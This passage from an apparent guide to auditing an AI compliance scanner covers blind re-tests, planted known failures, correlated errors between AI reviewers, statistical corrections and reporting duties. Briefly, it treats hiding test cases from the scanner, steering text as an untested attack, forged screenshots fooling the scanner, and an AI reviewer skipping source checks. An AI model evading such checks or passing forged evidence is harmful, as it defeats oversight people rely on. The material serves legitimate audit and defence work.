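The other good reason is a high expected error rate. For tests of individual transactions and balances, the FRC suggests a large sample or a complete examination where auditors expect many misstatements, and the same logic applies to the screenshots. If the company re-tested 30 of them and found about 10 false passes, about 30 more would remain among the other 90. Re-testing those 90 would find one false pass for every three checks, or six hours' work. Re-testing the 900 unsampled passes that rest on data read directly would find one for about every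 69 checks, or 138 hours' work.

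## Re-testing the sampled controls and planting known failures

The stratified sample contains 90 passed controls, 30 based on uploaded screenshots and 60 on data the scanner read directly. The best way to find the false passes among them without repeating the scanner's mistakes is re-performance by a reviewer who doesn't know what the scanner concluded.

### A blind re-test of the access review

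Suppose the quarterly access review sheet had three "remove" entries, but only two removal tickets were completed. The control's owner uploaded a screenshot of the sheet with the third "remove" changed to "keep", and the scanner passed the review because the two remaining removals matched the two tickets.

Even a careful reviewer who opens the screenshot the scanner checked will find the same match and sign off on a false pass.

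In a blind re-test, the reviewer receives the wording of the requirement, the period and the name of the system, but not the uploaded file or the scanner's verdict, confidence score or explanation. Before looking at any evidence, the reviewer writes down which records would show that the control worked and which would show that it failed. This makes it harder to simply accept the first evidence they find.

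The reviewer then uses their own login to get the original review sheet with its version history, the list of accounts on the day of the review, and the change history of each account marked for removal. The original sheet has three accounts marked "remove". IT disabled two of them on 18 June, but the contractor's account is still active long after the 14 days the company's procedure allows. The reviewer records a fail, the reason and the evidence used.

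No one opens the scanner's verdict to compare it until this point. The comparison reveals a false pass and a screenshot that differs from the original sheet, which gives the company cause to investigate.

The controls given to the reviewer should also include a sample that the scanner failed, so that the reviewer can't infer the scanner's verdict. This sample is also needed to calculate the miss rate. Re-testing 30 failed controls adds 60 hours of work.

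### How people respond to an automated verdict

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The product was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary practice. But people come to trust a scanner in much the same way, because most of its verdicts are right.

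Evidence about auditors is less direct. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) describes an experiment with 173 audit practitioners in which a data-analysis test had flagged possible fraud. Of those told they had developed the test themselves, 54% reported the warning to their supervisor or the company's management. That fell to 26% among those who had inherited the test from someone else, or 34% if a memo explained how that person had developed it. The test used data analytics rather than AI, and the auditors who did not report the fraud warning were ignoring it rather than accepting a pass. But an auditor who uses a tool provider's scanner is also relying on a test that someone else built.

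Some auditors make the opposite mistake and trust AI too little. In an experiment described by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), experienced auditors discounted good advice from specialists who used AI. This made them less sceptical of management, and they accepted more aggressive estimates. A blind re-test guards against both mistakes, because reviewers can't defer to or dismiss a verdict they haven't seen.

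Reviewers may also respond differently to harsh and lenient errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. When the work deserved 8, the teachers' own marks were 22% further from the correct one if the 5 was labelled as coming from an AI system instead of a colleague. The label made no significant difference when the work deserved 2. A false pass is a lenient error, like a 5 for work that deserves 2, so this result gives no reason to expect that people accept false passes more readily from AI than from a colleague. But the teachers tended to stay close to the suggested mark whatever its source, so a second reviewer shouldn't see the first reviewer's decision either.

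It is hard to say how large the effect would be among compliance staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias (relying too much on automated output) and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks similar to their own work.

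Showing people an AI's answer can also improve their work. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-ray images gave an answer before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. On those figures, feedback improves the average result if the AI is right more than about a quarter of the time. That is a good reason to show staff a scanner's verdict in their daily work. But a re-test is meant to count the cases where the scanner is wrong, and in those cases seeing its verdict makes people less accurate.

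Whoever re-tests a control should not see the scanner's explanation or its verdict. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested AI agents that investigate possible fraud and found that a coherent rationale created misplaced confidence and did not indicate better judgement.

The re-test form should ask for the same records and reasons for a pass as for a fail. If a fail requires a page of reasons and a pass requires one click, a tired reviewer will lean towards a pass. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

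Earlier research cited by Liu and Gao found that people rely less on AI advice if they decide before seeing it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) does not assume the benefit carries over unchanged to accountants, and warns that compulsory checks can become a formality or make a reviewer more attached to a mistaken first view. The reviewer should therefore be free to change their decision after the comparison, as long as the record keeps the original decision and the reason for the change.

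### Unchecked AI output and regulatory fines

*Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, 2026) reported in November that teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams that don't. Skipping these checks seems common. A month earlier, *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it* (Wright, 2026) described a survey of multinational companies in which 40% of compliance teams always or often acted on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review.

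The link with fines doesn't show that skipping checks causes them. An understaffed team may skip checks and also be fined for missing filing deadlines. Companies under many regulations have more ways to be fined and more output to check. Some of the fines may predate the company's use of AI. People who admit to skipping checks may also be more willing to admit to a fine. "Three times as likely" could mean 30% against 10%, or 3% against 1%.

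A more convincing study would compare similar companies, record whether the check was missing before the fine, and trace the fine to an error that a check would have caught. A company can measure its own false passes, so the case for re-testing passing results doesn't depend on this survey.

### Two reviewers and the "not shown" result

Human reviewers make mistakes of their own, so two people should re-test at least the riskier passes separately. Suppose they both re-test the 30 that rest on screenshots. They agree that 17 are sound and 9 are false, and they disagree about 4, with each reviewer calling two of those false. They agree on 26 of 30, or 87%. But each called 19 passes sound and 11 false, so they would have agreed on about 54% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

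Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.867 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) = 0.71

A score of 0.71 is respectable, but high agreement can hide poor work. Of the 60 passes based on data read directly, perhaps one is false. Two reviewers who called all 60 sound without opening a record would agree every time. The checker can guard against this by adding a few known failures to the set they review.

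A third person should settle the four disputes after seeing both reviewers' records and reasons, but not their names or the scanner's verdict. Often the reviewers looked at different records, and obtaining the missing one resolves the dispute. Sometimes they interpret the requirement differently, for example on whether a review finished on 2 July counts for the second quarter. Whoever is responsible for the requirement should decide this once, in writing, and the checker should apply the decision to every control it affects. If one of the four disputed passes proves false, the total for the group is 10 of 30.

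Some controls can't be marked pass or fail because evidence is missing. If the login system keeps its change history for only 90 days and nobody can find the original review sheet, the checker should record the result as "not shown". This result still counts as a false pass, but the checker should report it separately from proven failures, because the company needs to keep better records but may not need to repair the control.

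A reviewer who lacks access to a control's records should obtain it or list the control as untested. The reviewer shouldn't substitute an easier control, because controls with accessible records are more likely to be sound. If the scanner saved a file that it read directly from the source, the reviewer can test from that copy, but should note with the result that the re-test couldn't detect anything that went wrong before the scanner saved the file.

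### A second AI model as reviewer

People need 180 hours to re-test 90 passes at two hours each. A second AI model could read the evidence for all 1,080 passes for very little money. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), which tested AI systems on finding errors in psychology papers, GPT-5.5 read each paper for about 30 cents. The second model's reading is less useful the more often the two models make the same mistakes.

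*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of the 15 models in that study got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

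Two models that both wrongly pass a failed control have necessarily given the same answer. For a scanner, it therefore matters more how often the models are wrong about the same controls. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula:

Both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the example of 1,200 controls, the scanner misses a third of the 162 failures, which produces 54 false passes. If a second model had the same miss rate and its errors were independent of the scanner's, both would miss a ninth of the failures, or 18, and the second model would catch the other 36 false passes. It would catch fewer if the two models' errors were positively correlated.

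Measured correlations between models vary with the task. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between the answers of 15 open models that judged true and false statements. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine models that judged whether one sentence followed from another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These studies measured correlation in different ways, so the table is only a rough guide.

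| Correlation between errors | Failures both models miss | False passes the second model exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 18 | 36 |
| 0.25 (Gorbett and colleagues) | 27 | 27 |
| 0.39 (Kohli) | 32 | 22 |
| 0.77 (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 46 | 8 |
| 1 (same errors) | 54 | 0 |

The last row gives the expected result when both models read the same tampered file. If 30 of the 40 false passes based on screenshots came from edited images, a second model reading those images would probably confirm nearly all 30, however different its design.

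Adding more models helps less than it seems to. Kohli divided the nine judges' votes by the design effect, 1 + 8 × 0.39, and found that they were worth about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Using a second model from another company doesn't solve the problem either. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false statements if they came from different families, and 9.8% or 8.4%, depending on the method, if they came from the same family.

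Litvak's results seem more encouraging. The best system found 71 of 100 errors planted in ten papers, but all the systems together found 93. Litvak counted an error as found if any system reported it, whereas a vote needs most of them to be right. A company can use a second model in the same way, by having a person check every pass the model disputes. This produces more false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. If the second model agrees with a pass, that shouldn't count as a re-test.

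All seven errors that no system found were omissions, where someone had deleted information from the paper. Rows missing from a filtered export are also omissions, so a second model is least likely to catch them unless it can query the source system.

A model with that access may not use it. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts containing company figures and could look up each line of the original financial statement. Almost every review checked either nothing or everything, depending on the costs described in the prompt. In one experiment, all 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing a wrong figure corrected the figure. A company that uses an AI reviewer should therefore require it to look up the source record and keep a log showing that it did.

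Gorbett and colleagues also describe an easy check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. The checker asks a model to judge two opposite statements separately, for example that IT removed every marked account and that at least one marked account remains. If the model accepts both, it must be wrong about one. But the check won't catch a model that accepts the first and rejects the second while the contractor can still log in, because those answers are consistent.

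### Planting known failures

Re-testing passes shows how many of them are false, but when few controls fail, it gives little information about how often the scanner misses a real failure. At the healthier company described earlier, only 30 of 1,200 controls truly fail, so a random sample of 90 would include only about two failures. To find 60, the checker would have to re-test about 2,400 controls, twice as many as the company has.

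To avoid waiting for real failures to occur, the checker plants test cases that are known to fail, runs them through the scanner and counts how many the scanner passes.

To make a realistic case, the checker copies the real evidence for a control that worked and changes something so that the control should fail, such as the status of one ticket. All the other records then have to fit the change. In the access review, if the ticket was cancelled but the login history showed the account disabled, people could disagree about the right verdict. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of AI systems that do scientific research, researchers planted flaws that rarely occurred naturally. When they changed a program so that it tested a model on its own training data, they also edited the logs to match. A second person should confirm each planted failure before anyone uses it.

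The planted failures also have to be hard enough to find. Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the models found nearly all of them, and making a better set required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. A checker can base planted failures on known causes of false passes, such as edited images and out-of-date results. When the scanner reads data directly, the checker can feed it a recorded response from the login system with one entry changed.

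Testers should give the scanner each planted failure along with an unaltered copy of the same evidence under a different name. Without the unaltered copies, a scanner that failed everything would get a perfect score.

The checker should give the planted cases ordinary file names, dates and upload accounts, and spread them through the normal workload, to keep the scanner or its provider from detecting them. Sixty files that arrive together on a Sunday are easy to spot. The control owners and the provider shouldn't know which cases are planted. The checker saves the list beforehand with a hash and an outside timestamp, so nobody can later drop a case the scanner missed.

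Planted failures should not touch live controls. Leaving a real contractor's account open as a test would create the risk the control exists to prevent. The safest place for planted cases is a separate copy of the scanner with the same model version, prompt and settings. If the provider can't supply one, the cases may have to go through the live system, and the checker must then intercept any notices to control owners and remove the cases before the company publishes its report. Adding 60 failures and 60 sound copies to the 1,200 real cases produces 1,320 verdicts, so a second person should confirm that exactly the 1,200 real ones remain after the removal. The audit committee and the service auditor need to know about the exercise in advance, because a forgotten test file would be false evidence.

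Suppose the scanner catches 45 of the 60 planted failures. Its catch rate is 75% and its miss rate is 25%. Wilson's formula gives a range for the catch rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.75, n = 60 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 63% to 84%. The miss rate is therefore between about 16% and 37%, which includes the example's true rate of one third. The formula treats the 60 cases as independent draws from a large supply of similar failures. The checker would learn less from 60 small variations on six templates, for the same reason that several passes from one client are less informative.

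The average catch rate also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the scanner caught 18 of 30 planted failures in screenshots (60%) and 27 of 30 in directly read data (90%), for an average of 75%. If two thirds of the company's real failures involved screenshots, the expected catch rate would be 70%. The checker should report the two groups separately, because nobody knows the real mix exactly.

### Changing one decisive fact

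A scanner can also reject a planted case for the wrong reason, such as a blurred image, and still be credited with catching the failure. Changing one fact in the case and comparing the verdicts before and after helps reveal this.

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, used such a test on models that sort banks' alerts about possible money laundering. They removed an important piece of evidence that the model had cited, ran the model again, and measured whether it stopped citing that evidence and adjusted its reasons or decision as expected. On synthetic data, a model working from the alert alone scored 0.39 out of 1, one that had to cite retrieved evidence scored 0.57, and one with an added step that tested its answers against changed facts scored 0.76. Even the best system often failed to respond properly when its evidence was removed, although it already used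 the kind of check that the score rewards.

For the access review, the checker prepares two folders that differ only in whether IT removed the third account. In one, the ticket is complete and the login history shows the account disabled on 18 June. In the other, the ticket is cancelled and the account is still active. The scanner should pass the first folder and fail the second.

If the scanner passes both folders, it isn't giving the removal enough weight, perhaps because of a reassuring memo in the folder. If it fails both, something other than the removal is causing the failures, and it got the second folder right by luck. The checker should run the scanner on each folder several times, since verdicts vary between runs.

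Torres and colleagues also tested changes that shouldn't matter, such as the order of equivalent transactions. If a scanner's verdict changes when someone sorts the review sheet by surname, the scanner has a fault that no planted failure would reveal.

### Failures nobody thought to plant

A scanner could catch all 60 planted failures and still miss every case of a kind that the checker hadn't imagined. For example, if none of the files contains text written to steer the model, the 75% catch rate doesn't measure how well the scanner handles that attack. Litvak likewise acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. He considered estimating the number of real errors of each kind from how rarely AI systems catch them, but that method fails for errors that no system can find.

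Blind re-tests of randomly chosen passes can find new kinds of failure because they don't need a list of possible failures. If a re-test reveals that the scanner has been reading a test copy of the payroll system, the checker can add ten similar cases to the next round of planted failures. The checker should preferably do this without telling the provider, which might otherwise tune the scanner to catch those ten and little else.

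## Reading the results and acting on false passes

In the blind re-tests, 11 of the 90 sampled controls turn out to be false passes. Ten are among the 30 based on screenshots, and one is among the 60 based on data the scanner read directly. The checker now has to estimate how many false passes there are among all 1,080 controls, find out what caused them and decide who needs to know.

### The estimate and its range

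A third of the sampled screenshot passes were false, which projects to 40 of the 120. Among the other sampled passes, one in 60 was false, which projects to 16 of the other 960. The estimated total is therefore 56 false passes, or 5.2% of all passes.

Under XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530* (2011), New Zealand's version of the international sampling standard, auditors who test controls don't need to project errors explicitly, because the sample's error rate is also the projected rate. Applying that rule to this stratified sample, which had 11 errors in 90, would give an estimate of 132 false passes, more than twice the proper estimate.

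Chance affects both halves of the estimate. The usual measure is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. For a group of N passes with n sampled and a share p of those false, it is:

Standard error = N × √((1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / (n − 1))

This gives standard errors of 9.1 for the screenshots and 15.5 for the rest, which combine to √(9.1² + 15.5²), or about 18. The approximate 95% range, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is 21 to 91 false passes, or 1.9% to 8.4% of all passes.

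That range relies on the normal approximation, which assumes that estimates from repeated samples would form a symmetrical bell curve, and this assumption fails when the sample from the larger group contains only one false pass. If 14 of the 960 passes are false, a random 60 will include none about 40% of the time, one 38% of the time and two or more 22% of the time. Each false pass found adds 16 to the group's estimate, so the estimate can only be a multiple of 16. For this group alone, the approximate range runs from −14 to 46, although the true number must be at least 1 because the checker has already found one.

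Wilson's formula, which gave the range for the planted failures, is more reliable for small counts. Applying it to each group and combining the results gives a range of about 35 to 125 false passes. The estimate is still 56, but the true number could be much further above that than below it.

The company had set a tolerable rate of 5%, or 54 false passes, so the scanner has not met it. An estimate slightly under 54 wouldn't have been enough either. In a PCAOB example, an auditor can tolerate a $50,000 misstatement. A projected misstatement of $10,000 leaves a comfortable margin, but one close to $50,000 may leave too high a risk that the actual misstatement is over the limit.

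The company's staff have re-examined all 120 fails and confirmed 108. Adding the estimated 56 false passes brings the estimated number of true failures to 164, so the scanner missed about 34% of them. The wider range for false passes corresponds to a miss rate of 24% to 54%. The planted failures gave a miss rate of 25%, with a range of 16% to 37%, so the results of the two methods are compatible.

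### One error in a simple sample

Suppose the checker had instead drawn a simple random sample of 59 and found one false pass. That is 1.7% of the sample, but at 95% confidence, the share of false passes among all passes could be as high as about 8%, or more than 80 passes. If 5% of all passes were false, a sample of 59 would contain one false pass or none about one time in five.

The highest share of false passes consistent with the results is about the same for the stratified sample as for the simple one, even though the checker re-tested 31 more passes. The stratified sample is more useful for comparing false passes because it contains 11 of them, while the simple sample contains only one.

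### Looking for a common cause

XRB requires auditors to investigate the nature and cause of every deviation they find. The checker starts by listing each sampled pass with its evidence type, template, submitter, model version and date, then compares the share of false passes in each group. An invented breakdown of the 30 screenshot passes shows how this works:

| Group | Sampled | False | Finding |
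|---|---|---|---|
| Review sheets from the London office | 8 | 6 | Staff finished the review on 6 July, after the quarter had ended |
| Uploads by one manager | 4 | 3 | The image differs from the original sheet |
| All others | 18 | 1 | The model read an empty tick box as ticked |

Some London sheets give the date as 06/07/2026. The scanner read this in American order, as 7 June, and passed six late reviews. The other two London sheets have dates such as 18/06/2026, which the scanner read correctly.

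If the ten false passes had fallen at random among the 30, six or more would have landed on the eight London sheets only 0.7% of the time. That is strong evidence of a common cause, but it is weaker if the checker compared many groups. With 20 different groups, the chance that at least one looks this bad by coincidence could be as high as 14%. The checker still has to test whether the London false passes share a cause.

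The statistical evidence about the manager's uploads is weaker, because three or more of the four would be false by chance about 10% of the time. But three of the images differ from the original sheets, which is much better evidence than the rate. In one of them, the quarterly access review, someone changed the third "remove" to "keep". A checker who looked only at statistically significant groups would have missed the most serious problem in the sample.

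Groups also overlap. If only the London office uses a particular template, and one person uploads all its sheets, the rates can't separate the effects of the office, the template and the person. They also can't show the effect of model version here, because a single version read every file.

### Re-running the verdict without the suspected cause

To test the date explanation, the checker copies the six London sheets, replaces "06/07/2026" with "6 July 2026" and changes nothing else. The scanner now fails all six. It still passes unchanged copies, so the new verdicts don't come from ordinary variation between runs. Repeating each run a few times makes this more certain. The checker also rewrites the dates on the two sound London sheets, which should still pass. If they fail too, the scanner may be reacting to the edit itself.

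The company can run the original sheets through the previous model version to check whether an update caused the fault. If the older version reads the dates correctly, the company knows when the problem began and which verdicts to recheck.

In the manager's case, the scanner will correctly fail all three controls when re-run on the original sheets. This confirms that the uploaded images caused the false passes, but a re-run can't show who changed the images or why.

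### Comparing verdicts and reports

Some patterns appear only when the checker compares several records or reports. The checker first decides which lines should vary, such as results, dates, staff names and counts, and then looks for repeats in those lines. In the leaked Delve reports, the identical test results were more suspicious than the shared descriptions.

Within one company, a checker can find some reused evidence quickly by comparing the hashes in the verdict records. If the review sheets for two different systems have the same hash, someone uploaded the same file for both. Identical explanations from the scanner are weaker evidence of reuse, because a model often repeats phrases. But if the scanner gives "all three removals completed" as its reason on 15 controls, the checker should count the removals for each control.

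An audit firm can compare reports across clients, using the same calculation as for the Delve reports. Suppose 20 reports all state that no employee left during the period. The chance that all 20 are right is about one in a million if half of such companies lose no employees in that time, but 12% if nine in ten lose none. Because the result depends on this share, the firm should estimate it from payroll records or a similar outside source.

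A checker who compares only passes also has to allow for how the scanner selected them. Every passed access review will appear to have complete removals, because the scanner fails the others. Uniformity is suspicious only in a detail that doesn't affect the verdict, such as the time of day reviewers finished. Even then it may have an innocent explanation, like an automatic job that saves every sheet at midnight, so the checker has to use the source records to find out.

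### Why an average is the wrong answer to a common cause

The company knows how to find the group in which most passes are false, so it has reason to do more than correct the 11 false passes it found and report that about 5% of passes are false. Leaving the others alone might be acceptable if the errors were isolated and scattered across the list. But the 5% average understates the risk to a customer whose data is in the London office.

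When errors share a feature such as a location or a period, XRB suggests that auditors find and test every item with that feature. The company has 28 London sheets among its 120 screenshot passes, and 20 of those are still untested. It can check their dates in an afternoon.

Even a single error may share its cause with others. One of the 60 passes based on directly read data was false because the scanner's permission to read the ticketing system had expired and the scanner counted an empty result as a pass. Another 17 passes depend on the same connection.

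Setting aside the pass with the expired permission as a one-off can't justify a claim that fewer than 5% of passes are false. Somebody will probably suggest doing so, which would leave 59 sampled passes with no errors, exactly the number needed for the claim, but only because someone removed the error after seeing it. XRB allows auditors to exclude an "anomaly" from a projection only in extremely rare circumstances, and they must do extra work to establish, with a high degree of certainty, that the error doesn't affect the rest of the population.

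### Correcting a large set of verdicts with a small sample

Re-testing 90 passes takes 180 hours, so the company may want to correct next quarter's figures with error rates it has already measured. The formula given earlier calculates the reported failure rate from the true rate F, the miss rate M and the share A of working controls that the scanner wrongly fails. If R is the reported failure rate, solving for F gives:

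F = (R − A) / (1 − M − A)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which statisticians have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI verdicts, using error rates measured on cases that people have checked.

The planted cases can supply both rates. The scanner passed 15 of the 60 planted failures, so M is 25%. Suppose it also failed one of the 60 sound copies, so A is 1.7%. With a reported failure rate of 10%, the corrected rate is 11.4%, or 136 failed controls instead of the reported 120. The true number is 162, and chance errors in M and A explain the gap. If the scanner had passed every sound copy, the estimate would have been 160, so a single verdict changes it by 24 controls.

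With very few checked cases, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three checked examples of one kind in a film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the scanner barely distinguishes good controls from bad. In that case, 1 − M − A is close to zero, so small errors in the rates have large effects.

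If a scanner reports no failures, the correction can't help because its formula gives zero or less, whatever the miss rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. Only independent human checks could reveal those defects.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for combining many machine predictions with a few checked answers. In its simplest form, the method takes the average AI verdict and adds the average difference between the human and AI verdicts in a random sample. The stratified example already has this form. The scanner reported 120 failures, the re-tests add an estimated 40 and 16, and the review of the fails removes 12. The result is 164, close to the true 162.

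This method requires no assumptions about the scanner's errors, but the checked cases must come from the same population as the rest. If the scanner is inaccurate, the result can be less precise than one from the human checks alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the scanner's verdicts less weight when they are inaccurate.

### When the correction fails

The main advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that a company can reuse the error rates on later scans without checking a new sample each time, even if the number of failing controls changes. In a test reported in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the share of good cases in the checked set differed from the share in the full set. The correction stayed accurate to within 0.7 percentage points on average, while a rival method was off by as much as 14 points.

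But the error rates must stay the same. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied rates measured on a full set of cases to easier subsets, and 30 of the 35 corrected accuracy scores exceeded 100%. A compliance scanner's error rates may change with a new model version, a new office or a switch from reading data directly to reading screenshots. If the scanner misses 40% of failures in screenshots and 10% in data it reads directly, an overall miss rate of 25% would be wrong for both.

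Manipulated evidence changes the scanner's error rates, but the corrected figure can't reflect the change. Suppose 40 more controls fail next quarter, and their owners, who have learned what the scanner accepts, upload forged screenshots that all pass. The scanner still reports 120 failures and the correction still gives 136, although the true number has risen from 162 to 202.

A fresh random sample would probably expose the manipulation, provided that people check it against the source records. If they check the forged screenshots instead, their verdicts will agree with the scanner's, and prediction-powered inference will make no correction. Showing them the scanner's verdict first could have a similar effect. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges this weakness in its own labelling form.

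Even an accurate correction gives only the total number of false passes, so a company that knows it has about 56 still doesn't know which controls to repair.

### Preserving the evidence

The contractor's account is still active, so IT should save its status and login history and then disable it within the hour. Whoever repairs the other controls should also save the evidence first, because a repair can erase the proof that something was wrong.

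The company also saves the uploaded images, the original sheets with their version histories, and the scanner's full prompts and outputs. It suspends automatic log deletion. Someone outside the manager's department should save the records for the manager's uploads before anyone asks the manager about them.

Once an assurance firm has closed its file, it has to keep the file intact. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, the international standard for assurance work other than financial audits, has much the same rule as the PCAOB.

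### Separating error from suspected fraud

The London problem is an error. The staff wrote the true date on every sheet and the scanner misread it. The late reviews are control failures that managers should deal with, but nobody tried to hide them.

The manager's uploads are suspicious but could have an innocent explanation. The manager may have taken the screenshots from an early draft of the access review sheet, before the reviewer changed a decision. The sheet's version history would rule this out if no version ever had "keep" on the third account.

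The PCAOB expects fraud to lead to a broader inquiry than an error would, since someone who altered three images may have altered other things. The company should check the manager's uploads from earlier quarters and any systems where the manager could change a setting just before the scanner read it. Until the facts are clear, the record should state that the image and the original differ, without drawing any conclusion about intent. A lawyer should advise on the interviews.

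Under XRB's rule, if a missing record leaves an auditor with no suitable way to test an item, the auditor must count that item as a deviation. The checker treats a "not shown" result the same way. The PCAOB also wants auditors to consider whether the reason a record is missing casts doubt on the honesty of management or staff.

### Re-testing the affected groups

The company now re-tests every untested pass that shares a known cause. The invented example gives these results:

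| Group | Still untested | More false passes found | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| London sheets | 20 | 14 | 40 |
| The manager's uploads | 10 | 7 | 20 |
| Passes using the expired connection | 17 | 7 | 34 |
| Other screenshots | 60 | 9 | 120 |

The hours are for a full re-test of each control, though checking only the dates on the London sheets would be much quicker. The false passes in the last group have no known common cause, but about one pass in seven there is still false, so the company decides to finish checking the screenshots. It has now identified 48 false passes, including the original 11.

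The same causes may also have affected earlier results. The date fault could have hidden late first-quarter reviews in London, so the company should check those sheets even though nobody sampled them.

### Correcting or withdrawing the report

The company can correct its own dashboard at once, keeping the original verdicts in the record. If a service auditor has used the false passes in a signed SOC 2 report, the auditor has to decide what to do about that report.

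Auditors generally don't have to keep testing after they sign. But if they later learn of facts that might have led them to amend the report, ISAE 3000 requires them to "respond appropriately." The AICPA's standard for SOC 2 examinations also covers facts discovered afterwards, according to the contents list of the *Wiley Practitioner's Guide to GAAS 2023*. The PCAOB's *AS 2905* gives the most detailed procedure, which applies to financial statements but is easy to adapt.

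Under AS 2905, the auditor first establishes whether the new information is reliable and whether the facts existed at the date of the report. The contractor's account was open throughout the second quarter, so a later report on that quarter would meet both conditions. The auditor then considers whether the information would have affected the report and whether people who would care about it are still relying on it. If so, the next step depends on how quickly the auditor can work out the effect:

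- If the effect is clear, the client issues revised statements with a revised auditor's report, as soon as practicable.
- If the next period's report is about to appear, the correction can go there.
- If the investigation will take a long time, the client tells users now that they should not rely on the report, and that a revised one will follow.

Now that the re-tests are complete, the London failures fit the first case. The manager's uploads may fit the third case, because nobody yet knows how many earlier quarters they affect.

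A false pass may also mean that the auditor did too little work, even if the control turns out to have been sound. New PCAOB rules on such deficiencies take effect on 15 December 2026. Under the PCAOB's *AT No. 1 Examination Engagements Regarding Compliance Reports of Brokers and Dealers*, an auditor whose opinion lacks sufficient evidence must obtain more or act to prevent future reliance on the report. The only exception is when it is probable that nobody is relying on the report, and the PCAOB's *AS 2901* has the same exception for financial audits. Neither standard covers SOC 2 reports. Both are much stricter than the PCAOB's former attestation text, *AT Section 101 paragraph 99*, under which a practitioner who learned of such a problem "may wish to consider" the audit rule.

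### Telling those who relied on it

The client normally sends the notice. In the Journal of Accountancy's *What now?* (2015), Daniel Gartland, a risk consultant at the insurer CNA, says the auditor should then check that the notice was adequate. He adds that about a quarter of the audit claims in the AICPA's insurance programme came from third parties, so a delay can be expensive for the auditor as well as the reader.

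If the client refuses, AS 2905 directs the auditor to inform every member of the board. Unless a lawyer advises otherwise, the auditor then tells the client that the report must no longer accompany the financial statements, and tells regulators and every known user to stop relying on it. The auditor of a public company doesn't know who most of the shareholders are, so the regulator may be the only practical channel for reaching them. A SOC 2 report usually goes to a limited group of customers, and a company that logs each copy it sends can contact them all.

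The notice should be precise and factual, and the PCAOB advises against comments on anyone's conduct or motives. In the example, it could list the 48 controls that the company had reported as passed but that failed when re-tested, and give the dates. It should say that a contractor's account stayed open after April, and whether the login history shows any use of it. It doesn't need to mention the manager. It should also say that these 48 are only the failures found so far, because the company has re-tested 77 of the 960 passes that rest on directly read data.

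### Repairing the scanner and sampling again

Each cause needs a different fix. The scanner can apply the London office's date format, or return "not shown" when a date could be read two ways. It can read the review sheets from the source system instead of accepting screenshots. Querying the ticketing system for a ticket known to exist will reveal an expired permission.

The company then runs the planted failures and sound copies through the repaired scanner. A change that fixes British dates could easily break American ones, so the test set should include sheets from both countries. If the scanner catches the old cases, the repair has worked for them, but the provider may have tuned the scanner to those cases.

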